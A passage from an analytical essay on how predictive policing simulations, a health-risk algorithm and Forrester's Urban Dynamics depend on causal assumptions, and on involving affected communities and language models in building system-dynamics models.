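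PredPol's defenders objected that the company does not predict drug crime or use arrests. The Markup (2021), a news site that investigates technology, also noted that Lum and Isaac's study contained none of the company's predictions. Lum answered the defenders' objections in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016). The study's records included reports of drug crime that had not led to an arrest. Lum and Isaac had chosen drugs because health surveys offer an independent measure, which most crimes lack.

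Another objection was that people do not always use drugs at home. Lum replied that most drug use happens indoors and that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession, not dealing. This doesn't fully answer the objection, since people also carry drugs away from home, but they would have to travel an enormous amount to explain a 200-fold difference in arrests.

Lum replied more broadly that critics who trust crime reports must believe the police hear about crime equally everywhere and that only arrests are unequal.

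### Bogotá: victims who don't call the police

Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) tested that belief in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* with data from Bogotá, where the chamber of commerce surveys about 10,000 people on whether they have been victims of crime and whether they reported it. In the first half of 2014, the share of residents who had been victims ranged from 5% to 18% across the city's 19 districts, and the share of victims who went to the police ranged from 13% to 33%.

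Two districts show the problem:

| | Usaquén | Kennedy |
|---|---|---|
| Residents who were victims | 18% | 13% |
| Victims who reported the crime | 13% | 28% |
| Residents who reported a crime | 2.3% | 3.6% |

Usaquén has 38% more victims per resident, but Kennedy has 56% more reports.

Akpinar and colleagues generated six years of artificial crime with a formula like PredPol's and thinned it to match each district's survey figures. They trained one model on all the crimes and another only on the reported ones. Each model picked 50 one-kilometre-wide squares as hotspots every day for 189 days, and the researchers repeated the simulation 50 times. The model trained on all the crimes gave each district about the right number of hotspots, while the one trained on reported crimes gave Usaquén 20.4% of the hotspots it should have had and Kennedy 126.1%.

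They also measured how much true crime a square needed before the model would flag it. The average minimum was 0.27 expected crimes a day in Kennedy and 0.73, or 2.7 times as much, in Rafael Uribe Uribe, where only 15% of victims report crimes. Both figures are low because the simulation scaled the population down to a fortieth of its real size. A simple moving average of past crimes produced much the same skew, so the aftershock formula did not cause it.

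Dividing each prediction by the district's reporting rate to correct for unreported crime made the number of hotspots per district about right in many cases, but it often picked the wrong squares. Suppose two squares in Usaquén have 8 and 15 crimes. At a reporting rate of 13%, the police can expect three reports, and by chance two may come from the quieter square. Dividing by 0.13 then gives estimates of about 15 crimes in the quieter square and 8 in the busier one, so the total is right but the ranking is wrong. Another limitation is that the survey records where victims live, which may not be where the crimes happened.

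Bias here means a mismatch between patrols and actual crime, and it does not follow wealth or class in any simple way. Usaquén is one of Bogotá's richest districts. The bias also does not grow, because patrols in this simulation neither uncover nor prevent crime. She and her colleagues adapted the set-up for their policing case and made the discovery of crime depend on where the hotspots were.

But policing can also affect whether people report crime. Akpinar and colleagues cite a study of Milwaukee in which residents, especially in Black neighbourhoods, became far less likely to report crime after news of police violence against an unarmed Black man. A model trained on reports would then send fewer patrols to those neighbourhoods, however much crime they had.

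### Kent: hotspots from random crime

Chapman, Grylls and colleagues (2022), in *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing*, argue that the choice of model can create a biased feedback loop even when the starting data are unbiased, so better records alone may not prevent one. PredPol's formula reflects the "near repeat" thesis that one crime makes others nearby more likely for a while. A department that uses the formula relies on this theory, whether or not local crime follows it.

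In one simulation, researchers scattered crimes at random over a grid of 1,600 squares. Police recorded crimes at a background rate of 30%, which the researchers estimated by comparing British police records with a national crime survey. Police were more likely to record a crime where the algorithm predicted more crime. The feedback loop was visible by day 10, and by day 48 the squares had separated into a heavily recorded group and a lightly recorded one, even though crime was equally likely everywhere.

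Two further tests undermine the claim that the model is to blame. When patrols produced no records, the algorithm correctly treated random crime as background. When the background rate was higher and patrols added little to it, the squares did not separate. Both tests used the same algorithm and changed only how crimes became data. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, make this objection to the first test. They also suspect that hotspots appeared because only ten areas received police. That doesn't fit the method printed in the paper, which raises the chance of recording gradually across the grid as predicted crime rises.

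The random-crime experiment does show that clean starting data do not prevent a feedback loop. Lum had made the same point about Oakland, but concluded from it that any reasonable model would have given similar predictions from the same records. The two positions differ less than they seem to, because a loop needs both an algorithm that follows the records and patrols that add to them, and removing either one stops it. To learn what a particular algorithm contributes, researchers have to keep the recording rule fixed and change the algorithm, which Chapman and colleagues did not do.

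Their test on realistic data was inconclusive because there were so few crimes per square that recorded crime hardly tracked true crime, with or without a feedback loop. The paper calls these data "Kent-like" and describes their source, Hackney, as an urban region of Kent, but Hackney is a borough of London.

### What the Los Angeles trial tested

Brantingham and colleagues studied real patrols. Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department received daily maps with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. Each day's map was randomly selected to show boxes chosen by either PredPol's algorithm or a police analyst, and the officers did not know which. This gave 510 usable days, 249 with the algorithm's map and 261 with the analyst's.

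The racial make-up of the people arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day, either across the divisions (p = 0.70) or inside the boxes (p = 0.40). Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on the algorithm's days, but the algorithm had also picked places with more crime:

| Division | Arrests per recorded crime, analyst's boxes | Arrests per recorded crime, algorithm's boxes |
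|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 14.9% | 8.5% |
| North Hollywood | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Southwest | 10.3% | 10.7% |

Only the fall in Foothill was statistically significant. These ratios are less reassuring if patrols themselves add to recorded crime. Suppose a box has 20 recorded crimes and 2 arrests, and extra patrols then uncover 20 more offences and make 2 more arrests. The ratio is still 10%, but arrests have doubled. In the published version, Brantingham and Mohler, two of the three authors, disclose that they co-founded PredPol and were directors of it.

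The trial is good evidence on whether switching from an analyst to this algorithm changes who gets arrested that day, but it could not have detected a slow feedback loop. Algorithm days and analyst days alternated at random in the same places, so any offence officers uncovered on an algorithm day would have been in the records that both the algorithm and the analyst could use the next day. A loop would have shifted both sets of maps, and comparing them would have shown little. The design treats the days as exchangeable, which assumes that such carry-over doesn't matter. To measure it, a police department would have to keep some areas on the algorithm and others off it for years, and track where the patrols went.

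The Oakland loop was also less likely because the algorithm's inputs were burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars, which victims usually report, rather than drug offences or arrests. Brantingham and colleagues say that pessimism may be warranted if a department switches to crimes that officers have more discretion to pursue. They add that the trial cannot show whether arrests were already biased. The difference between analysts and the algorithm could be zero even if both sent officers to the wrong places.

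Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, studied the effects of patrols within the boxes that PredPol marks on its maps. In November 2019, a large, unnamed American jurisdiction added two types of burglary to the crimes PredPol used to draw those maps. The software kept computing boxes from the original list of crimes, but officers no longer saw them, so Jabri could compare similar boxes with and without instructions to patrol. The patrols reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 crimes per 1,000 boxes. There was weaker evidence that they increased recorded traffic incidents.

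Racial disparities in arrests also grew. For serious violent crime this was because arrests of white people fell, and for traffic incidents it was probably because arrests of Black people rose. This is consistent with the Los Angeles result, because officers there had boxes to patrol every day and only the method of choosing them varied.

Jabri's findings imply that the direction of the loop depends on the type of crime. If patrols deter burglary, the loop is balancing, because a patrolled area produces fewer burglary records and the algorithm directs patrols elsewhere. If patrols uncover traffic offences and the software counts them, the loop is reinforcing. Evidence on deterrence is mixed, however. Akpinar and colleagues cite a trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, that found no significant reduction in crime, and another in Pittsburgh in which serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hotspots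 and 24% in chronic ones.

### Baltimore: three methods in eight settings

The practical alternative to predictive policing is usually an older method, though critics often compare it with perfectly fair patrols. Semsar and colleagues therefore compared PredPol with hot spots policing in Baltimore, where the police began using predictive software around 2018. Hot spots policing sends officers to places with many recent crimes. The researchers modeled it with kernel density estimation, which turns crime locations on a map into a smooth surface of crime density. One version used the past month's records, and the other used about a year's, roughly the amount PredPol received.

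The simulation replays real police records for 300 days from 1 January 2019. Each day, an algorithm distributes the officers over the city's neighbourhoods. If a neighbourhood has k officers, the chance that they detect any given crime there is

1 − 0.5^k,

which is 50% for one officer, 75% for two and 0% for none. Victims or witnesses may also report crimes. The next day's predictions use only the crimes that someone detected or reported, on top of the full records from before the start. Semsar and colleagues varied three things:

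- the number of officers, 40 or 400
- the chance that someone reports a crime, 0 or 0.4
- the crimes in the data, either all types or aggravated assault only

This gives eight settings, and they ran each one 20 times. They measured accuracy as the share of crimes that officers detected. For racial fairness, they compared Black and white neighbourhoods on their average share of officers and on the ratio of that share to their share of crime. Two further measures captured inequality among individual neighbourhoods, regardless of race.

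Averaged over the 300 days, PredPol was the most accurate method in seven of the eight settings and second in the other. It had the smallest racial gap in share of officers in five settings, and the smallest gap in officers relative to crime in six. It also treated individual neighbourhoods most equally in six. The one-month version of hot spots policing was the least accurate in six settings and the least equal between neighbourhoods in all eight. Using a year of records improved its accuracy and equality between neighbourhoods, but gave it the largest racial gaps in most settings.

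The trends were less favourable to PredPol. The table counts the settings, out of eight, in which each measure got worse during the run.

| What got worse | PredPol | Hot spots, one year | Hot spots, one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality between neighbourhoods | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| Racial gap in officers relative to crime | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Racial gap in share of officers | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Accuracy | 5 | 3 | 6 |

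(The paper gives two accuracy figures for the one-month version, and the lower one presumably belongs to the one-year version.) PredPol's gaps also grew fastest on most measures, while the one-year version usually changed most slowly. On the last day, the one-year version was the most accurate in six settings. Semsar and colleagues warn that the ranking might reverse in a longer run.

Accuracy correlated with equality between neighbourhoods, but not with racial fairness. The detection formula partly produces the first correlation. Suppose a city has two officers and two neighbourhoods with the same amount of crime. Placing one officer in each neighbourhood detects 50% of all crimes, while placing both in the same one detects only 37.5%. With four officers, an even split detects 75% and putting them all in one neighbourhood detects 47%. Spreading officers out therefore increases detection,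 and the gain is larger when there are more officers, which may be why the correlation was clearer with 400 officers.

### Why attention drifted towards white neighbourhoods

When Semsar and colleagues used all types of crime, PredPol's targeting drifted towards white neighbourhoods in most settings. Most of the neighbourhoods it over-policed most often were white, including Mount Vernon and Canton. When they used only aggravated assault, the targeting drifted towards Black neighbourhoods. Black neighbourhoods still received more officers on average in most simulations, so the direction of the drift does not show which neighbourhoods ended up with more police.

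This also explains some apparent improvements. The racial gap shrank only in settings where one group had more officers at the start and the trend favoured the other. If Black neighbourhoods begin with more officers and the trend favours white ones, the gap shrinks to zero and then reopens in the opposite direction, so a run that stops early shows only the improvement.

Semsar and colleagues conclude that both data and model matter. Their design supports this better than the Kent experiment could. Different algorithms gave different results under the same recording rule, and the drift changed direction when the same algorithm was given different crimes. It is less clear that feedback caused the drift. None of the eight settings switches feedback off, and the locations of crime may change with the seasons during a run from January to late October. Lum and Isaac compared their results with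 a run without feedback. A similar run for Baltimore, in which the algorithm receives every record wherever police patrol, would show how much of the drift comes from the crime itself. Semsar and colleagues stopped the simulation at 300 days because changes in crime would have become hard to separate from the effects of feedback, but the same problem affects the shorter run.

Semsar and colleagues also treat police records as the full truth about crime, though they acknowledge that this is false. They call a neighbourhood over-policed if its share of officers exceeds its share of *recorded* crime. If the records exaggerate crime in Black neighbourhoods, as they did for drugs in Oakland, patrols that match the records are biased, but this measure would not count those neighbourhoods as over-policed. The simulation can therefore detect only the bias that the algorithms add to the bias already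 in the records.

The simulation replays past crimes, so patrols cannot deter them. A burglary that happened in March 2019 happens again even if officers are outside the house. This removes the balancing loop that Jabri's evidence suggests for serious crime, and may make the gaps grow too fast.

The simulation leaves out the Bogotá mechanism because it uses a single reporting rate. It applies a rate of 40%, a national average weighted by Baltimore's mix of crimes, to every type of crime in every neighbourhood. Two neighbourhoods with 100 crimes each would therefore both produce about 40 reports. If their real rates were 50% and 25%, one would produce twice as many reports as the other, and an algorithm trained on them would direct more patrols there from the first day. If Black residents of Baltimore are less willing to call the police, as in Milwaukee, this would pull patrols away from their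 neighbourhoods. Semsar and colleagues say that modelling different reporting rates would affect their results. They also point out that officers may be more vigilant in an area that the software has marked as risky, whereas in the simulation only the number of officers matters.

They recommend that cities run such local simulations before adopting any system. A useful next step for the Baltimore simulation would be to vary reporting by neighbourhood and let patrols prevent some crime, since either change could alter the direction or speed of the drift. The table shows how each study's conclusions depend on its assumptions.

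| Study | Conclusion | Assumption that drives it | What a different assumption could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland, without feedback | Black residents face twice the targeting of white residents | A drug survey shows the true pattern of crime | If police records were the truth, the same patrols could look proportionate |
| Oakland, with feedback | Predictions concentrate on places already targeted | Patrols add 20% to recorded crime and prevent none | Deterrence would work against the concentration |
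| Bogotá | Districts where few victims report get too few patrols | Reporting rates differ by district | Equal rates would remove the skew |
| Kent | Hotspots form from random crime | The chance of recording rises with predicted crime | If patrols add no records, no hotspots form |
| Los Angeles trial | The algorithm does not change the racial make-up of arrests | One day's patrols do not affect later days | With carry-over, a slow loop could affect both kinds of day unnoticed |
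| Baltimore, averages and trends | PredPol is fairer on average, but its gaps grow faster | Records are the full truth, and patrols deter nothing | Deterrence could slow the growth, and biased records could hide a larger gap |
| Baltimore, direction of drift | Attention moves towards white neighbourhoods with all crimes, and Black ones with assaults | One reporting rate applies everywhere | Unequal reporting could strengthen or reverse the drift |

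## Where a model's assumptions come from

The researchers who simulated patrols in Baltimore could not determine from police records whether patrols prevent burglaries, or whether victims in some neighbourhoods report less crime, so they had to assume the answers. Any model of a social system needs assumptions about which things affect which, how long the effects take and how people respond to a decision. Modellers can look for these assumptions in records, or ask specialists, the people affected by the decisions or, more recently, a language model.

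### What records leave open

Suppose 1,000 people apply to a bank for loans, and it approves half of them. A year later, 400 of the approved applicants apply again, but only 200 of the refused ones do. Refusal may have discouraged people, or the bank may have refused many seasonal workers who already planned to leave the area. Both explanations fit the records, but they give different forecasts for a rule that approves everyone. Under that rule, 800 of the 1,000 would apply again the next year if refusal discouraged people, and 600 would if the refused applicants were leaving anyway. The bank could separate the two explanations if it had recorded who was a seasonal worker, but it would have done so only if somebody had thought seasonal work mattered.

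Many causal models can produce the same dataset, so a modeller usually cannot identify the right one from the data alone. Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus make this point in an article reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, a university course reader. In their example, a government decides who gets a work visa, and the data cover each applicant's country, religion and type of work. Anyone worried about religious discrimination would want to know whether religion directly affects the decision. But a graph with an arrow from religion to the visa decision can generate the same data as a graph without that arrow, unless the modeller adds further assumptions.

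Experiments like the one with Black-sounding and white-sounding names on résumés can settle some of these questions. But Kusner and Loftus point out that few aspects of ethnicity are as easy to change as a name, so such experiments can understate discrimination. For the remaining questions, they recommend consulting experts, especially social scientists, and the people the algorithm will affect.

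Records also miss effects that take longer to appear than the period the records cover. A default stays on a credit report for seven years, so a bank with five years of data cannot have followed any borrower from a default to its removal from the report.

Martin and colleagues advise modellers against leaving out a variable because they have no data on it. Leaving it out amounts to assuming that its effect is zero, which they think is probably the worst assumption of all. They would rather take a plausible value from people who know the system and then vary it to see how much it matters. Their claim about zero is too strong as a general rule, since a guess with the wrong sign is further from the truth than zero is. But zero is still a guess and needs the same scrutiny as any other.

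### A health algorithm that measured spending

A widely used American health algorithm illustrates the effect of one wrong assumption. Hospitals and insurers use such software to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra nurses and appointments. By industry estimates, these tools score about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one used at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile of risk for its programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

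The software was meant to find the sickest patients, but it predicted each patient's health care costs. Using cost to stand in for sickness makes a causal assumption that sicker people spend more on care and that little else affects spending. The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients. At the 97th percentile of predicted cost, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

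The algorithm did not use race as an input, and a routine check of its cost predictions would have found little wrong. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients, so the predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. The error was treating cost as a measure of need, because care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions.

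Suppose each chronic condition adds $2,000 a year to a white patient's costs, and an equally ill Black patient costs $1,800 a year less. A Black patient with five conditions then costs $8,200, the same as a white patient with about four. More accurate predictions don't help, because software that predicts costs perfectly will give the two patients the same priority. Better data or a better algorithm would only make this result more certain.

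Knowing that Black patients in America receive less care than equally ill white patients would have exposed the error. Obermeyer and colleagues say researchers had known about the resulting gap in spending for at least two decades. They list possible reasons, including poor transport, jobs that leave no time for appointments, discrimination and distrust of doctors. Everyone in their study had insurance, so a lack of it cannot explain the gap.

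Once somebody has this knowledge, the remedy is fairly simple. The team trained three new algorithms in the same way, each to predict a different outcome, and looked at the patients whom each placed at or above the 97th percentile:

| What the algorithm predicts | Share of all costs among those patients | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
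| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Any of the three could seem a sensible measure of who needs help, but the last selects almost twice as many Black patients as the first. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients nationwide and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers predicted a combination of health and cost instead, this excess fell to 7,758.

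*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care Datasets* presents a statistical method that compares possible outcomes and picks the least biased, and reports that it works in this case with only 1,024 patients. A developer could use it to catch such a problem before the software is finished. But the method chose among the same three outcomes that Obermeyer and colleagues had used, so somebody still had to know enough about American health care to suspect that spending was a poor measure of illness and propose an alternative.

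### Experts at the wrong end

Doctors already took part in the decisions at this hospital. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked patients at random among those with the same score, 18.3% would have been Black. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, though Obermeyer and colleagues interpret it as a slight correction by the doctors. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%.

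*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that the clinicians may not have known that a low score could reflect years of undertreatment. It also suggests that data scientists may not have seen how unequal access would distort a measure based on cost, and that compliance staff may have lacked the training to check for it. These explanations are guesses about what people knew, but they fit the figures. A doctor looks at one patient at a time and sees a score, not the formula behind it. Her knowledge would have been more useful when the team was choosing what to predict.

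Broccia and colleagues try to bring in such knowledge earlier. In their method, staff who know how a process actually works join experts on bias to map each step and ask where unfairness could start and how it might spread. They rate each hazard by likelihood and impact, then look for a change to the process, such as an independent review. The researchers applied the method to recruitment at an international machinery company and a public institution of higher education, and flagged up to 27% of the steps and other elements in the process. The staff found the hazards realistic and most of the remedies appropriate, but doubted that all the remedies could be put into practice.

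That favourable response measures whether the staff agreed with the analysis, not whether hiring became fairer. The researchers also reconstructed the two processes from interviews with practitioners. A recruiter can explain how the shortlist is made but may not know why good candidates never apply.

### Forrester's city

Consulting specialists doesn't help much if they all share the same perspective on the problem. The best-known example in system dynamics is *Urban Dynamics* (1969), Jay Forrester's model of how a city grows and declines. According to *A Systemic Shift*, a study of the model and its diagrams, Forrester had no training in planning. In 1968 the university gave John Collins, a former mayor of Boston, the office next to Forrester's, and they began to talk about cities. In *How the Urban Decay Crisis Was Solved*, Forrester recalls that Collins could ask almost anyone in Boston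 politics or business for their Wednesday afternoons for a year, and that the model grew out of those discussions.

The model has nine stocks, three each for businesses, housing and people. As housing ages, homes for managers become homes for workers, then homes for the "underemployed", Forrester's term for people with little or irregular work. The Harvard Crimson's *An Answer From the Computer* (1971) describes a 250-year run in which the city fills its land over the first 100 years, and worker housing lasts about 50 years before it decays into housing for the underemployed.

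Forrester used the model to test four popular programmes: jobs for the underemployed, training, subsidies for welfare and education, and low-cost housing. According to Reason's *The Limits of "Urban Dynamics"*, each programme improved conditions for a while and then left them worse than before. Forrester considered low-cost housing the most damaging, and concluded that a city should demolish slum housing and make room for new businesses.

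A model's results can depend heavily on one assumed causal link. Bartelet's *Slum dynamics* explains that the number of underemployed people moving to the city in Forrester's model depends on how attractive it is to them, and that vacant low-cost housing is one of five factors in that attractiveness. Suppose a city has 1,200 low-skilled workers and 1,000 jobs for them, and it builds homes for 100 more. If workers from elsewhere move in, unemployment among this group rises from 17% to 23%. If the homes go to workers who already live in the city in overcrowded flats, unemployment stays at 17% and the overcrowding eases. A modeller who expects workers to move in will include a link from housing to migration and will find that housing programmes backfire. The simulation calculates the size and timing of the harm, but the finding that housing does harm depends a good deal on the modeller's decision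 to include that link.

The model's boundary matters as much. In Forrester's model, people who leave the city go into a cloud at the edge of the diagram and are no longer tracked. If the city demolishes their homes and they move away, its unemployment falls, even if they are just as poor somewhere else. Forrester judged a city by its economic health, so he had no reason to track people after they left. The speech recogniser's average accuracy rose in the same way when badly served users left.

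Critics noticed early that the results of Forrester's Urban Dynamics model suited some political views better than others. Reason, a libertarian magazine, remarked that the results should not surprise readers who favour laissez-faire. In *Assumptions In Forrester's Urban Dynamics Model And Their Implications*, Babcock (1972) used a "normalized" version of the model to look for built-in bias, then adjusted the model to fit urban data and examined how its equilibrium and policy predictions changed. Martin and colleagues recount that other critics objected that the model reflected the worldview of Forrester and his collaborators and neglected that of people who lived in cities.

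*A Systemic Shift* goes further and argues that even the layout of the diagrams is political. All the boxes look alike, which makes the drawing seem neutral, but the most valuable stocks sit towards the top left, where the reader begins. This argument is weaker than the ones about migration and the boundary, because some box has to go at the top left of any diagram. It is also a little unfair to a method that put its assumptions on paper. Babcock could analyze Forrester's equations because Forrester published them, and he could not have analyzed a mayor's opinion about housing in the same way. A conclusion isn't false just because its author was likely to welcome it, and researchers can investigate whether new low-cost housing draws poor people into a city.

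Still, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored a pilot project in Lowell, Massachusetts, that used the model.

### Building a model with the people in it

The criticism of *Urban Dynamics* helped lead to group model building, in which people with different views of a problem build the model together. Community based system dynamics is a version of this for people who live with the problem. It also aims to teach them to use the tools themselves, so that they can challenge the modeller or build the next model without one. Most participatory methods only collect information from these people about a problem that an outsider has defined.

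A group might use it to study a clinic with enrolment software like the one above. Patients, nurses and the software's developers meet over several sessions.

**The group agrees on what is going wrong.** It draws a graph over time, called the reference mode, that shows the trend so far, the trend members want and often the one they fear. The gap between the current and desired trends is the problem the model has to explain. Members may disagree about what to plot on the vertical axis. For example, a manager may want to plot the clinic's total costs, while a patient may want to plot the number of very sick people who get no extra help. Martin and colleagues warn against choosing a quantity just because figures for it exist, which is roughly how spending came to be used as a measure of illness. The graph also keeps the model small, because the group only needs to include what could affect the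 plotted quantity.

**Participants draw the links.** A patient says that people who get no help give up and stop making appointments. A nurse says that the programme prevents expensive emergencies. Each statement becomes a signed arrow in a causal loop diagram. The patient's arrow closes a reinforcing loop, because fewer appointments mean lower spending, a lower score and no place in the programme the next year. The nurse's arrow closes a balancing loop, because a patient who joins the programme costs less, so she gets a lower score and may lose her place.

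**They add numbers and run it.** Where nobody has measured an effect, the group uses a value that its members find plausible, and tries others. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but the first costs $9,000 a year and the second $7,500. The clinic enrols anyone who cost at least $8,000 the year before. The table shows the difference in their spending, with one new link at a time. (The figures are invented.)

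| Link added to the model | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,500 | $1,500 | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Each year without help lowers spending by $500 | $1,500 | $2,000 | $2,500 | $3,000 |
| Being in the programme lowers spending by $1,500 | $1,500 | $0 | $1,500 | $0 |

The models give the same results in year 1, so a single year of records could not have distinguished them. With the patient's link, the gap between the two patients grows every year, whereas with the nurse's link, the first patient goes in and out of the programme. In year 2 of the nurse's version, the two patients look equal only because neither now costs enough to qualify.

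**They compare and revise.** If the simulated trend doesn't resemble the reference mode, something is missing or wrong, so the group rechecks the links and the clouds on the edge of the diagram. It might decide that patients who give up on the clinic go to an emergency room across town. The nurse's link would also need work because its sign is uncertain, even if an experienced nurse was quite sure of it. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, programmes of this kind mainly prevent emergencies but increase spending on primary care and help at home, and they don't reduce costs overall.

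### Does taking part improve the result?

In the paper that proposed the method for machine learning, Martin and colleagues say that the health algorithm's error would probably not have happened if Black patients had helped to define the problem. This is plausible but untested. Patients may know that they get less care than they need, but they are unlikely to know that the software uses spending as a measure of illness. A developer would have to tell them this and then listen to their response. A health economist who had read the literature could also have quickly pointed out the problem.

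Affected people are harder to replace as a source when nobody has written down what they know. A local clinic would not learn from a journal article that its patients stopped coming because the bus route changed. Affected people also have a claim to take part regardless of what they know, because the reference mode includes a judgement about which trends are bad, and they will have to live with that judgement.

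There is little evidence that participation leads to better decisions. Martin and colleagues cite projects on maternal and child health, food supply, alcohol abuse and mental health as successes. These projects show that communities can build such models, but the paper reports no measured outcomes from them. A proper test would give the same problem to several teams, let only some of them work with the people affected, and check which teams had predicted the harm. Kusner and Loftus give a more modest example, in which the statistician Kristian Lum invited people who had been through bail decisions to speak at conferences for researchers who study bail algorithms. This led to closer collaboration, including a 2018 tutorial on what pre-trial detention does to people. Nobody built a simulation, but the researchers' understanding improved.

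Use of the method on a real AI product is even harder to document. *Applying Community Based System Dynamics (CBSD) during the Product Development Process*, a 2021 conference talk, says in its abstract that it will explore how companies could use the method, but names no product. Martin and colleagues' lending model was only an illustration, so it isn't an example of real use either.

### Cost, scale, conflict and misuse

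Martin and colleagues tell developers to expect these sessions to be slow and painstaking. They suggest adding them to companies' existing planning meetings, and stopping at a diagram if that is enough. A diagram would have been enough for the health algorithm, because drawing an arrow from access to spending beside the one from illness shows that spending reflects more than illness. Predicting how fast a gap will grow does require a quantitative simulation, which takes considerable work.

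Martin and colleagues concede that scale is a problem, and they leave to further research how a company with customers all over the world could hold sessions everywhere. But a group in one place can find a mechanism that the company then looks for in its data from other places. The health algorithm's manufacturer did this when it checked a finding from one hospital against data on 3.7 million patients. This method would miss a mechanism that exists only where nobody held a session, so the company would still have to choose carefully where to hold them.

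When participants disagree about how the system works, the group can run both versions, as with the patient's link and the nurse's, and see what evidence would decide between them. In that example, four years of spending records would be enough. Simulation can't resolve disagreements about what to aim for, such as when a lender wants more loans and a debt adviser wants fewer. Martin and colleagues want communities to negotiate what fairness means, but it matters who is in the room and who runs the meeting, as it did in Forrester's Wednesday afternoon group meetings.

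Misuse seems to me the most serious of the four worries, because a better model makes it easier. If families explain to a lender exactly when they run out of money and which bills they skip first, the lender learns when to offer them an expensive loan. Martin and colleagues recognise that a precise model of a community's weaknesses could help someone exploit them, and reply that companies should treat its members as partners rather than mine them for data. That helps if the members can refuse, but it changes little if the company keeps the model and can use it as it likes. The group would need to agree before the first session on who owns the model and which uses are forbidden, and some information is probably better left out.

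### Language models that draw the diagram

Part of the work of building a model is turning what people say into diagrams and equations, and language models can now do much of this. Reinholtz (2025), in *Human-Guided, AI-Accelerated System Dynamics via Pipeline Algebra*, built a system around OpenAI's o3 model that reads a text, draws a causal loop diagram, checks it for errors and translates it into a working simulation. In one test, it extracted the loops from Irving Janis's theory of groupthink, which says that close-knit groups make bad decisions because their members suppress their doubts. It did better than 43 graduate students and matched the instructor's version, in under 15 minutes per run. In a second study, it turned diagrams into simulations within minutes while an expert corrected it.

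Newer models have since overtaken o3, so drafting a diagram is unlikely to remain the bottleneck. But the groupthink test measures how well the system recovers a theory from a text, not whether the theory is true. If a bank's manual says that people default because they are careless with money, a system that recovers theories perfectly will include that causal link in its diagram even if the claim is false.

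Reinholtz also had the system check its own model. The system took a reference mode, the trend the model should reproduce, from written sources and refined it with a web search. It then adjusted its loops and numbers until the simulation reproduced that trend. This check catches a diagram that cannot produce the trend, but passing it is weak evidence that the diagram is right, since quite different loops can produce the same curve and the same language model supplied both the curve and the loops. Reinholtz leaves the decisive judgements to human experts.

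A language model might have helped a good deal with the health algorithm. Unequal access to care was in the published literature, and a developer who asked why spending might be a poor measure of illness would probably have found that explanation in the first answer. Language models are most useful for knowledge that somebody has written down. Their answers won't include last month's change to a local bus route unless someone has mentioned it online, and what a community adds to a model is often unwritten knowledge of this kind.

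### Language models that play the people

More ambitiously, researchers can use language models to stand in for the people in a simulation. A researcher describes a loan applicant to the language model, says that the bank has refused her, and asks what she does next, instead of writing a formula for how often refused applicants try again. Thousands of such answers give the researcher a simulated population without anyone having to specify its behaviour.

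The model bases its answers on text, however, and much of the text about a disadvantaged group comes from people outside it. When the model plays a Black patient who missed an appointment, it may give distrust of doctors as the reason, because a lot has been written about that. Some patients do distrust doctors, but others couldn't get the afternoon off work, and evening appointments would help them far more than a campaign to build trust. If the model gives distrust as the reason nearly every time, the simulation will make the campaign look like the better choice. The study would then report a common belief about the group instead of how the system treats it.

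Johnson (2026) provides some indirect evidence in *Measuring the Machine*, which compares a language model's answers to the World Values Survey with those of people in different countries. On having homosexuals as neighbours, the model's answers were closest to those from Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those from the Netherlands. PaLM, a Google model from 2022, also answered differently depending on whether the question was how important or how *unimportant* religion was in its life. Johnson averaged over several versions of each question to reduce the effect of wording. In other tests, GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, altered or even reversed the values in texts it was given.

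These models are old, and they were answering for themselves and not playing a particular person, so the results cannot show how well a current model would imitate a loan applicant. The method of comparison is still useful. Johnson looks at the whole spread of answers instead of the most common one, and measures how far the model's spread is from a country's with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In its standard form this is

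D = Σ p × ln(p / q),

where p is the share of real people who give an answer and q the share of simulated ones. It is zero if the two match for every answer. Suppose 70% of real applicants would try again after a refusal, but 90% of the simulated ones do. Then

D = 0.7 × ln(0.7 / 0.9) + 0.3 × ln(0.3 / 0.1) = 0.15.

The most common answer is the same in both populations, so a test that compared only the most common answers would find no error. But a feedback loop applies the answer repeatedly. After five refusals in a row, 17% of the real applicants would still be applying, against 59% of the simulated ones, and the simulation would largely miss the group that had given up. To calculate D, the bank has to ask real applicants what they did after a refusal, and it can then put the 70% straight into the simulation.

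## How accurate a simulation of society can be

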